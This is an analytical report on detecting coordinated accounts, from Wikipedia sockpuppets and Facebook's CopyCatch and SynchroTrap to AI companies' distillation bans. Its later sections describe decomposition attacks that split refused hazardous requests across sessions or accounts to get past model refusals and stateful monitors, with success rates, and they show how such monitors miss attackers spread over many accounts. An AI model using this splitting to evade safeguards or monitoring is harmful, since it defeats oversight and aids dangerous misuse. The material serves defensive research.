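The program links pairs of accounts whose overlap exceeds a threshold, then searches the network for dense groups, in which most pairs are linked. Five accounts, for example, form 10 pairs. If 9 of those pairs are linked, the group deserves a closer look. If the accounts only form a chain with 4 links, the two at the ends may have nothing in common.

Unlike many of the clusters of user embeddings described earlier, these groups are based on coincidences that an investigator can check. But the coincidences don't prove abuse. For example, volunteers at an "edit-a-thon", an event where people meet to improve articles on one theme, edit the same pages in the same few hours and probably use the same internet connection.

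### Attempts on Wikipedia

In *Sock puppet analysis and detection via Wikipedia edit behaviors*, Milito (2014) compared sockpuppet groups with groups of separate, uncoordinated editors by examining overlaps in time, graphing each group and looking for alliances within it. Some differences were very strong and others only moderately useful. An edit-a-thon would be a harder comparison, because its participants coordinate but are innocent.

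*SocksCatch* (Yamak, Saunier and Vercouter, 2018) detects sockpuppets and then groups the detected accounts. Grouping helps an investigator who already has a long list of sockpuppets and wants to know how many operators are behind it. But a program that flags accounts first can group only those that looked suspicious individually. It would miss the three accounts that split a forbidden job in the first section's example. It may also place an innocent account that it flagged by mistake in somebody's ring.

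Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues built another kind of network in 2020 while studying undisclosed paid editing. Bayer (2020) summarised their work for Wikipedia's community newspaper in *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020*. The team started with 1,006 paid accounts exposed in 23 sockpuppet investigations and added 98 they had identified manually. The nodes of their network were articles, and two articles were linked if the same user had edited both.

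The articles by paid editors were less tightly connected than the others. Genuine editors work on many pages in their field, while paid editors mostly keep to the few titles they want to promote. A search for the densest parts of this network would therefore find enthusiasts before a paid ring. An operator who used a separate account for every article would create no links between articles.

The researchers' detector relied on simple features of articles and accounts, such as the share of an account's edits that changed fewer than 10 bytes. Paid editors often make about ten tiny edits to gain the rights of an established user before they create a promotional article. The detector apparently did not use the network, and its AUROC was 98.3%.

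A Wikipedia editor who had assembled the dataset recalled in a comment under Bayer's article that the detector had classified half of a set of unseen articles as paid work, "so clearly not much help in practice". The editor allowed that it might have improved since. No published data supports this informal recollection, but it is consistent with the earlier sections' warnings about samples that make detection look easy.

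### CopyCatch and false Likes

Facebook could test group detection on a far larger scale. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that searched for false "Likes" on the Pages of businesses and other organisations. A user can like a Page only once, so anyone who sells Likes needs many accounts. Accounts are hard to obtain, so the seller has to reuse them for many customers.

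CopyCatch looks for a set of at least n accounts and m Pages in which all the accounts liked each Page within a certain period. The paper's example sets n to 20, m to 5 and the period to one week. The week can be different for each Page, so the accounts could like one Page in January and another in June and still form a group. A looser version tolerates a few missing Likes. CopyCatch relies on repetition rather than weighting Pages by popularity, since 20 strangers might well like a famous singer's Page in the same week but are very unlikely to match on five Pages.

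Checking every combination of accounts and Pages would take far too long, so CopyCatch starts from a randomly chosen Like and gathers the accounts that liked the same Page at around the same time. It then looks for other Pages these accounts have in common, drops the accounts that don't fit, and repeats. It needs no labelled examples and has run on datasets of up to 10.4 billion Likes.

They also ran the program 20 times on 3.3 billion Likes, with new random starting points each time. In the runs after the eleventh, an average of only 13% of the accounts it caught were new, so it had probably found most of the groups that met its definition. Groups too small or too slow to meet that definition would not appear in any run.

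In February 2013 Facebook's investigators examined 22 randomly selected groups and found that all 22 had obtained their Likes by deceit. With so small a sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%. Only 5 groups consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had produced the Likes in 13 groups, stolen passwords in 2, other malware in 1 and social engineering (tricking the account holder) in 1.

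In 17 of the 22 groups, the accounts apparently belonged to different people who had not agreed to take part. A detector trained to recognise one person's habits might have missed them, because most of each account's activity came from its real owner. Facebook removed some of the accounts' Likes from the past month and stopped them from liking Pages for the next month. This was sensible, since a permanent ban would have punished many victims.

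Beutel and colleagues reported that false Likes generally declined over about the first three months. Their evidence is a graph of the number of users caught, with no scale on its vertical axis. Other defences were running at the same time, and the graph would also fall if sellers had learned to avoid detection.

### SynchroTrap and two million accounts

CopyCatch could handle only actions that a user performs once, such as liking a Page. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, introduced SynchroTrap, which also works for repeated actions. It records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is either the target, such as a Page or an Instagram profile, or the IP address the action came from. Two actions match if they have the same object and occur within a set time of each other, for example one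 hour. Because it compares times directly, SynchroTrap can match edits to the same page at 14:59 and 15:01, which the page-and-hour lists above would miss.

SynchroTrap then calculates the Jaccard similarity of two accounts over a period such as a week. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so the program compares only accounts that share an object. It stores the number of matches for each day and adds up these counts at the end of the week. It links pairs above a threshold, and all accounts connected by links, directly or through other accounts, form a cluster.

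This procedure has the chain problem, because one accidental link can join two unrelated groups. Cao and colleagues reduced the risk by discarding small clusters. Facebook's security team set the minimum size at 200 accounts, having found that nearly all users in larger clusters were malicious. Facebook also cancelled an account's action only if it matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster. This protected much of what the real owner of a hijacked account had done.

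The minimum of 200 accounts makes sense for Facebook but would rule out most of Wikipedia's cases. The sockpuppet groups on Wikipedia's lists in 2020 averaged about nine accounts. Operation Orangemoody had 381, so it would have met the minimum only if most of its accounts had acted on the same targets at about the same time.

The following results are for August 2013. Security staff estimated precision by inspecting random samples of the accounts.

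| Activity | Groups | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

These figures are much better than any classifier in the Wikipedia experiments achieved on a realistic sample. Even so, a precision of 99.0% for Page Likes implies about 7,300 innocent accounts among those flagged in a single month. Many of their owners probably only had to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs), because Facebook challenged suspicious accounts this way instead of banning them at once.

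Some of the samples may have been very small. Cao and colleagues report that the reviewed accounts in the app category were 28.6% fake, 21.4% taken over by social engineering, 42.9% by malware and 7.1% by other means. These percentages match 4, 3, 6 and 1 accounts out of 14. If staff reviewed only 14 accounts in that category, a precision of 100% is weak evidence.

Facebook could compare SynchroTrap with its existing defences for Likes, follows and logins, and those defences had missed about 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap caught. The older defences mostly watched for abrupt changes in one account's activity, but an operator with thousands of accounts can keep each one's activity fairly low.

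### What happened after the launch

Cao and colleagues followed SynchroTrap for its first 11 weeks in operation. The number of accounts caught each week for false Likes and Instagram follows dropped after the first month, then settled at around 100,000. They suspect that SynchroTrap caused the drop, either because attackers ran short of accounts or because they paused to protect the ones they had. Some attackers may also have changed their behaviour enough to escape. The weekly totals don't show which of these happened.

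Depending on the activity, between 5% and 15% of the detected accounts were later detected again. Either the attackers or the real owners had passed Facebook's challenge, and the accounts then took part in another attack. A test on a fixed dataset could not have shown this, because the accounts in it can't react to detection. It would also have been unlikely to show how many of the accounts were hijacked, which Facebook's staff learned by investigating them.

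Facebook could undo much of the damage by removing Likes and follows, so its detection program could run daily and weekly jobs instead of checking actions as they happened. An AI company that discovers a distillation campaign after a week can close the accounts, but it can't take back the answers it has already given. Cao and colleagues suggested using the detected groups to train faster classifiers that could stop later attacks in real time.

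Neither paper gives the thresholds Facebook used, for understandable security reasons. Cao and colleagues also withheld the number of accounts that each of Facebook's other methods caught, saying only that SynchroTrap found "a fairly large portion" of them. We therefore know SynchroTrap's precision but not its recall, even against the malicious accounts Facebook already knew about. Neither paper reports how many innocent users complained.

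The theoretical guarantee does not fill this gap. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of accounts that could act on one target without detection. With their example settings of one hour for a match and one week for the comparison, the limit is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true limit is surely far lower, but a proven limit this high gives a company no practical assurance.

Both papers describe Facebook as it was more than a decade ago, and large platforms seem to have published few comparable figures on group detection since. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, supports the general approach. It recommends looking for fake behaviour instead of fake accounts, since operators increasingly use old accounts that they have taken over. It adds that generative AI can express one message in many different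 ways, which makes it harder to find a campaign by its wording. Shared targets and timing can still be compared when the wording varies.

### Starting from the damage

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, September 2026) reverses the usual order. Its program first looks for signs of manipulation without identifying the accounts involved, and only then checks which accounts were repeatedly present.

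For product reviews, the program compares a batch of star ratings with the product's earlier ratings. It measures how far, on average, the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Even honest batches differ from earlier ratings, so the program subtracts the difference expected by chance to get the batch's score. An account's score is the sum of the scores of the batches it contributed to. If an account reviewed three products whose batches scored 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, its score is 0.4. An account can't get a high score just by being active, because negative batch scores cancel positive ones.

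The researchers tested this by planting invented accounts in real Amazon reviews. In each affected batch of 30, they raised six ratings to five stars. They compared each planted account, which took part in eight batches, with an identical account in unaltered copies of the same batches. The AUROC was 74.4%.

They also compared the new score with a co-activity score, which measures how often accounts reviewed the same products together. The planted accounts either distorted ratings or acted in fixed teams, but not both. The new score alone had an AUROC of 62.4%, the co-activity score 75.0%, and the two combined 87.4%. The test's design partly explains the improvement, since each score was useless for one of the two kinds of account. But a company that faces both kinds of behaviour would have good reason to use both scores.

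Finding the planted accounts among about 1.68 million real reviewers was much harder. An investigator would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts on average to find half of them. Starting with the most active accounts would have taken only 907, because few real reviewers had contributed to as many as eight of the batches. That shortcut depends on how the researchers set up the test, but the 5,144 figure is still a reason not to rely on the AUROC alone.

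The method also failed when the manipulation happened to make a batch look more normal. In one test with only three changed ratings per batch, the AUROC fell to 18.2%, so the program usually ranked the manipulators as less suspicious than their innocent twins. An AI service would face a more basic problem, because an operator who only wants to collect answers has no rating to distort. The company would need to monitor some other distribution, such as the mix of topics in its traffic.

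### Abuse of a commercial security product

CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses, has a problem more like an AI company's, because it has paying customers, private logs and very few confirmed cases of abuse. An intruder may use a stolen login to switch off a customer's protection, and an attacker may use the product to practise evading it. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, September 2026) describes how the company now looks for such behaviour.

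The system combines browser details, potentially harmful actions, information about IP addresses, customer data and existing security tickets. For instance, it estimates how often a user has used a given browser, so a first login with Firefox by someone who has always used Chrome looks unusual. An algorithm that needs no labels selects the most unusual events. The system then scores these events using risk factors that investigators have ranked from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad". The scoring is necessary because rare behaviour, such as using an uncommon business network, may be harmless.

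Of 28 known cases from a three-month period, the system found 11 (39%) and the company's older rules found 1 (4%). Drew and colleagues describe this as about ten times more effective, but the ratio is very uncertain because the counts are so small. If the rules had caught two more cases, the ratio would have been less than four. The researchers had also tuned the system on the same data.

A five-month live trial provides better evidence. Investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system, a precision of 13.3%, and 71 of the 1,925 they reviewed from the rules, or 3.7%. The new system was about 3.6 times as precise, and 19 of its 23 cases had not appeared among the rules' most serious alerts. But the rules led to more of the confirmed cases, so the company would have been unwise to switch them off.

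Almost seven out of eight alerts from the new system were still false. This is tolerable when a person reviews a few dozen alerts a month, but not if the system blocks customers automatically. The system shows investigators which risk factors raised a score, and during the trial they noticed that some factors kept causing false alarms. The developers then corrected or removed those factors.

The system scores single events and does not look for groups. CrowdStrike could presumably add a search for shared targets and timing, but Drew and colleagues don't report one.

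They withhold some details of the features so that attackers can't exploit them, but they do disclose that the system raises a user's score if the company already has a related security ticket open. Some of the 28 test cases may have come from such tickets. The system may therefore have received credit for finding people investigators already suspected, much as the Wikipedia classifiers did when they used reverted edits. A test without the tickets would show how much the system can discover by itself.

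## What AI companies and governments report about coordinated accounts

CrowdStrike published how many of its alerts were correct. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported far larger groups of abusive accounts, and US security agencies have made similar accusations, but no AI company seems to have published how often it links accounts by mistake. The reports are good evidence that coordinated accounts exist on AI services and that companies find some of them, but weaker evidence about which methods work, because the companies keep most of the details secret.

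### Anthropic's three campaigns

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from three campaigns, which the company attributed to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
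| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Request metadata is the technical data attached to each request. Anthropic doesn't say which parts were revealing. Anthropic also used IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

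Anthropic explains most clearly how the accounts were connected in DeepSeek's campaign, which was by far the smallest. Anthropic thought the synchronised traffic came from operators spreading requests over many accounts to collect answers faster and avoid detection. Facebook's SynchroTrap also looked for synchronised activity, but among accounts that shared a Page or an IP address rather than a payment method.

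Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged thousands of exchanges each. The accounts were of several types and reached Claude by different routes, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognise them as one operation. It would probably also have been hard for a program to group them by similar behaviour. Anthropic relied on metadata instead, much as Wikipedia's checkusers rely on technical data when edits alone don't show whether one person runs two accounts.

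Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. A sudden shift shared by many accounts could help a program detect coordinated groups, but many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. The program would therefore need to look for a rarer coincidence, such as accounts that all switched in the same hour and kept sending the same prompt template.

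Anthropic does not disclose how many of the 24,000 accounts it banned, how long the campaigns lasted, or how sure it had to be before counting an account as part of a campaign. It has built classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools for finding coordination across many accounts. A behavioral fingerprint could be a learned user embedding or a short list of counts, such as requests per hour. The company has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which operators most often used to open fraudulent accounts.

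### OpenAI's July 2026 campaign

In the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI's models, by contrast, each account did very little. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the activity started at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, about four each, that fitted the same extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), adds that not all of the 16,000 attempts succeeded.

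Four requests give a classifier very little evidence of a user's habits. OpenAI could find these accounts because the requests were unusual. When accounts share a rare request, that is strong evidence that they are connected, as it is when Wikipedia accounts edit the same rarely edited page.

But grouping accounts by method doesn't establish that they had one operator. OpenAI found it unclear whether all the activity was related. It attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and Johnson's report does not give the size of that cluster. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so people with no connection to the campaign could find the technique too. Some of the 15,000 users may have copied it from each other.

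It is also uncertain how the total grew from 4,000 to 15,000 in about three days. More accounts may have joined, or OpenAI may have searched its logs more thoroughly and found accounts that were already active. The second explanation would reflect better on the detection method, since the first would mean that the operation kept expanding after OpenAI had seen its peak.

OpenAI banned accounts, improved its controls on new sign-ups, expanded its monitoring of networks and fixed the flaw. It also shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, asked for more information, but OpenAI declined "for security reasons".

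### Resellers and their customers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so laboratories there buy it from resellers. A reseller's proxy network spreads requests over accounts on Anthropic's service and on cloud platforms that offer Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic doesn't say whether those 20,000 accounts were among the 24,000 in its headline figure. If they were, most of the 24,000 belonged to one reseller, and some of the requests sent through that reseller's accounts came from customers who had nothing to do with copying Claude. The number of exchanges would then be a better measure of the campaigns' size than the number of accounts, provided that Anthropic correctly separated the copying requests from the other customers' requests.

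According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Experts at Google and several security firms similarly told Johnson's outlet that black and grey markets supply thousands of individual accounts for models such as Claude and ChatGPT. An account bought on such a market may carry an earlier owner's history. Its first few months of requests would then mislead any program trying to learn the current operator's habits, just as the real owners' activity could have misled such a program about Facebook's hijacked accounts.

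OpenAI has tried to make resale easier to police. Under usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, a business needs OpenAI's approval before it lets customers connect directly to OpenAI's models, 日本時事新聞 reported. Developers who only build a model into an app don't need that approval. The policies also prohibit using OpenAI's models or their outputs to help create a competing model, even on someone else's behalf.

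These rules simplify detection, because OpenAI no longer needs to know which of a reseller's customers was copying the model. If it can show that one unapproved business runs the accounts, it has grounds to close them all. But the reseller's innocent customers lose their access too, and some may not have known that the reseller was breaking the rules.

### An influence operation

Companies have also found coordinated misuse other than distillation. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to write short comments and make political cartoons attacking US technology policy and tariffs. Their users also asked for help designing systems to monitor social media. OpenAI banned the accounts.

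It reports that the accounts wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location). Neither signal is much use for linking accounts. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so a student in Shanghai who wants help with an essay would also do both.

The accounts' other requests were much more revealing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers this case and a related one. Accounts asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports about the operation, including its security precautions. They asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms and had the model extract usernames and arrange data for spreadsheets. They also used invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. An X account that OpenAI considered probably fake later posted an image that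 one of the ChatGPT accounts had edited with AI.

Wikipedia's investigators see a ring's finished edits but would rarely see anything like these work reports, while an AI company may see both the operators' drafts and their reports to their managers. Two accounts that edit the same internal report are very likely to belong to the same organisation, even if their styles and schedules differ. This evidence is only available when operators are careless enough to also use the AI service for their office work, but finding it doesn't require a classifier trained on past cases. A search for rare phrases shared by several accounts' documents might be enough.

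OpenAI judged that the accounts in the tariff campaign "likely originated in China", which is a much weaker claim than naming an operator.

### Who was behind the accounts

Finding that accounts belong together does not establish who runs them, and there is little public evidence about who does. Anthropic has "high confidence" in all three of its attributions, but it has described its evidence without publishing it. Metadata that matches several senior employees is hard to explain by coincidence. Timing that fits a company's product plans is weaker evidence, because AI companies release models often and a long campaign will probably overlap with some launch.

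Johnson pointed out that OpenAI's post about the July campaign cites no technical evidence for blaming people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article includes no reply.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have something to gain from their accusations. They compete with the companies they accuse, and both want government action. Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. OpenAI also supports stricter export controls, along with a law that would let the US government identify and punish foreign organisations that copy American models. These interests don't make the accusations false, but they are a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can examine.

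The US government agrees with the companies. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 that found "deliberate, industrial-scale" activity by foreign entities, mainly in China. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

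Anthropic's own misuse report of the same month also covered distillation. The company discussed distillation again in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) and accused Zhipu, which the agencies call Z.AI, of copying the cybersecurity abilities of leading US models.

Several accusers name the same companies, but this is independent confirmation only if the agencies have their own evidence. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models copied and the skills targeted without explaining how they know, and they may have got much of the information from the American companies.

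Parts of the list are also odd. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so nobody would have needed fraudulent accounts to copy it.

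Traffic that a company has traced to the right laboratory may still not be distillation. The agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Some of its employees' requests may therefore have been ordinary programming, which would still break Anthropic's rules on access from China but is not distillation. A researcher who labelled every account traced to MiniMax as part of a distillation campaign could therefore train a classifier on ordinary programming mislabelled as distillation.

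### Mass bans and innocent customers

OpenAI gave its most general account of enforcement on 20 November 2026, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 日本時事新聞, the company looks for connections in the features of requests and accounts, and bans the whole group when it finds a violation. It bans several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply over the summer.

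At 20,000 bans a week, OpenAI would pass the total on Wikipedia's 2020 sockpuppet lists in a little over eight weeks. Volunteers could not compare so many accounts by hand, so software presumably makes or at least prepares most of the decisions.

OpenAI has given no figure from which to calculate how many of the banned accounts were innocent. As an illustration, if its precision equalled the 99.0% that Facebook's staff measured for false Likes, 20,000 bans a week would include about 200 innocent accounts. At 95%, they would include 1,000.

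When an AI company bans accounts as a group, one mistake can shut out many innocent users. Suppose a program correctly finds a ring of 500 accounts, then wrongly connects it to a small company whose 30 employees use the same VPN and pay with one corporate card. If OpenAI bans the group, all 30 employees lose their accounts. An AI company could reduce this risk by asking the owners of weakly connected accounts for more identification before closing them, much as Facebook used CAPTCHAs.

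The day after OpenAI's announcement, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 warned of such chain reactions in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). It wrote that if one account were exposed, every account connected to it would be banned and the owners would lose their data. It described this with a word for the old practice of punishing people for the crimes of their relatives or neighbours. The warning was addressed to people who run many accounts, so it is not evidence that OpenAI has banned ordinary customers by mistake.

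Complaints from banned users could not settle the question either, because an honest customer and a reseller who has just lost 300 accounts would both say they had done nothing wrong, and only OpenAI has the logs. Appeals would be more informative if the company published how many people appeal and how many get their accounts back, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Even those figures would undercount the mistakes, since many people would open a new account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

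The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied material is worth less. This could make it harder to notice when a customer has been wrongly suspected. Someone whose account is closed knows about it and can appeal, but a customer who gets slightly worse answers may never find out, and could use them in a research project or a piece of software. The measure would be reasonable for a group that investigators have already confirmed, but risky for accounts that a program has only flagged.

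Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid false alarms. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use, and that their success against misuse so far has been mixed.

### What the companies measure

The companies publish figures for some of their defences, but these concern single requests. OpenAI tested how often six AI models acting as attackers could extract its models' hidden reasoning. The attackers could change tactics in response to what they saw, and had only the information available to any outside user. Their average success rate in extracting reasoning from earlier questions was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the safeguards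 changed between the tests, so the improvement can't be credited to the safeguards alone.

Nothing comparable seems to exist for account linking, perhaps partly because it is harder to test. OpenAI can write an attack and see whether it works, but it doesn't know who really owns the accounts on its service. The number of banned accounts is no substitute for a test, because it would rise if detection improved, if there were more abusive accounts, or if the company banned more people by mistake.

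In October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new defences had reduced the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. However, the company can only count the collection it recognises, so successful evasion would also look like a reduction. 日本時事新聞 describes the result more narrowly, as a fall in the amount of reasoning extracted through Anthropic's own infrastructure. By that measure, extraction by operators who had moved to another company's cloud platform would no longer be counted.

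Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's November document gives no such rate. Anthropic acknowledged that it still charges for blocked requests and that some developers had to change their software. The share of customers affected can't be calculated from the error rate, because the errors could be spread across all customers or concentrated among a few developers whose work resembles distillation.

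Better protection for single requests may make account-level detection more important. OpenAI trained two copies of one model on material from a stronger model, giving one copy the full hidden reasoning and the other only the summaries that users can see. When both could reason at length, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 38.4% on SEC-bench Pro, a cybersecurity test, and the copy trained on summaries scored 30.6%. On another test, ExploitBench, the scores were 36.0% and 26.2%. With much less room to reason, however, the copy trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, by 18.0% to 13.6%. Summaries may therefore still be worth collecting, and operators who can no longer get the hidden reasoning could collect them by sending ordinary-looking requests in bulk. A filter that checks one request at a time would probably not stop them.

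AI companies seem to connect accounts with methods closer to CheckUser and SynchroTrap than to the neural networks tested on Wikipedia. They name payment methods, IP addresses, metadata, timing and repeated prompts as signals. No company appears to have said that it links accounts with user embeddings like those in the Wikipedia experiments. Some may do so privately, since OpenAI's phrase "features of requests and accounts" could include embeddings.

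An AI company could publish an error rate without revealing its signals, as Facebook did for SynchroTrap. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred banned accounts might be enough to estimate the rate, as long as the reviewers had some evidence beyond the signals that led to the bans, since otherwise they would mostly be agreeing with the detection program.

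## Simulated misuse of AI services

Outside researchers lack access to AI companies' logs, so they test detection methods on simulated misuse. In these simulations, detectors work fairly well when all of an operator's requests come from one account. When the operator uses many accounts, results range from moderately good to useless, depending largely on how closely innocent requests resemble the harmful ones.

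### How researchers build a test

Researchers start with goals that an AI model would refuse to help with. A second model, usually a weaker one without safeguards, splits each goal into requests that look harmless and combines the answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the innocent example of someone designing a robot, who might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. These questions have little in common beyond the project they serve.

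The researchers then mix these requests with ordinary traffic, often from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They run a detector on the mixture, giving it either the current request alone, one user's history, or all users' requests.

A good result shows that the requests contain a signal a program can use. It doesn't show how common such misuse is among real users, because the researchers decide how many harmful requests to include. Liao and colleagues note that measuring this would require private company logs. The mix of harmful and harmless requests also affects precision, as the mix of cases did in the Wikipedia experiments.

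Simulations can also contain accidental clues. For *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of harmless requests, then found that all of them contained the same 162-character introduction. A simple classifier could tell them from the attackers' requests with an AUROC of 99.99%. Once the researchers deleted the introduction, the AUROC fell to 48.9%, no better than guessing.

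### Remembering a user's most suspicious requests

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write more dangerous versions of questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, models with strict safeguards refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 biology questions. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions.

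Splitting the questions helped an attacker get around GPT-5's refusals. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all the biology questions and got 1.3% right. A weak model that scored barely above chance on its own got 50.6% right by sending GPT-5 fragments of the questions and combining the answers.

For the detection test, the researchers labeled fragments of these questions as harmful and fragments of the original WMDP questions as harmless. Both sets covered similar subjects, so topic alone did little to distinguish them. Llama Guard, a safety filter that checks one request at a time, had an AUROC of 60% on the fragments and 71% on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering a forbidden question directly. Training the filter on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 76% and 89%.

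The stateful defence keeps up to 30 of a user's requests, those with the highest suspicion scores, and gives them to a language model that judges the user as a whole. If it kept the 30 latest requests instead, harmless ones would soon push out the suspicious ones. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUROC rose from 71% for single requests to 86% for users, but with the retrained Llama Guard it rose only from 76% to 79%.

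The cost in false alarms was high. The table shows precision when each defence found 90% of its targets.

| Harmful share of an attacker's requests | Single-request filter | Stateful defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

The stateful defence held up much better when attackers diluted their requests, but more than four in five of its flags were still wrong. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the filter's precision appears to count requests and the stateful defence's counts users. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also list "false positive rates", but these are the share of flags that were wrong, since each is exactly 100% minus the precision. They don't report how many of the test users were harmful, so readers can't calculate the share of innocent users flagged.

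### Counting what a user has acquired

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose tracking what the AI has given a user instead of how suspicious the user's requests look. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model marks which of these components the AI's answers contain. It does not read the user's requests, because people can easily invent an innocent reason for asking.

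Magnet then counts a component as acquired if any session supplied it. Suppose an attack has five components. One session supplies the first (10000), another supplies none (00000), and a later one supplies the third and fourth (00110). The user's inventory is 10110, or three of the five, so a threshold of 60% would flag the user. Repeated or irrelevant sessions don't change the inventory.

The two case studies were a phishing kit for stealing passwords and an improvised incendiary weapon. The researchers tried both on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 1,080 runs. They counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded when one prompt contained all the steps, 26% when the steps came one at a time in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. Splitting up the steps made no meaningful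 difference for two of the models.

The researchers then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Isak and Dressman don't state a false positive rate, but their figures fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 other scenarios. Magnet would then have found 126 attacks and raised 6 false alarms, a false positive rate of 3.6%. The detector that used the 20 most suspicious messages would have found 121 attacks and raised 7 false alarms. Most of the benefit therefore came from considering several sessions together, and Magnet itself added about five more attacks.

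Some of the supposedly innocent scenarios were failed attacks. Flagging one of these counted as a false alarm, although a company would probably want to know about the attack.

Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. It also never removes anything from an inventory. This helps it detect operators who work slowly, but the inventory of someone who has used the service to teach computer security for three years may also contain most of the components of a phishing kit.

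### The assumption of one stable user

Both defences depend on the company being able to link all of an attacker's requests to one user. If an operator obtained each of the five components through a different account, no inventory would contain more than one component, so Magnet would flag nobody.

Account linking would have to connect an attacker's accounts. If it missed a link, the attacker's inventory would stay split. If it wrongly linked two innocent customers, their combined inventory might contain a complete attack. A reseller's account would cause the same problem without a linking error, because it already combines the activity of several customers.

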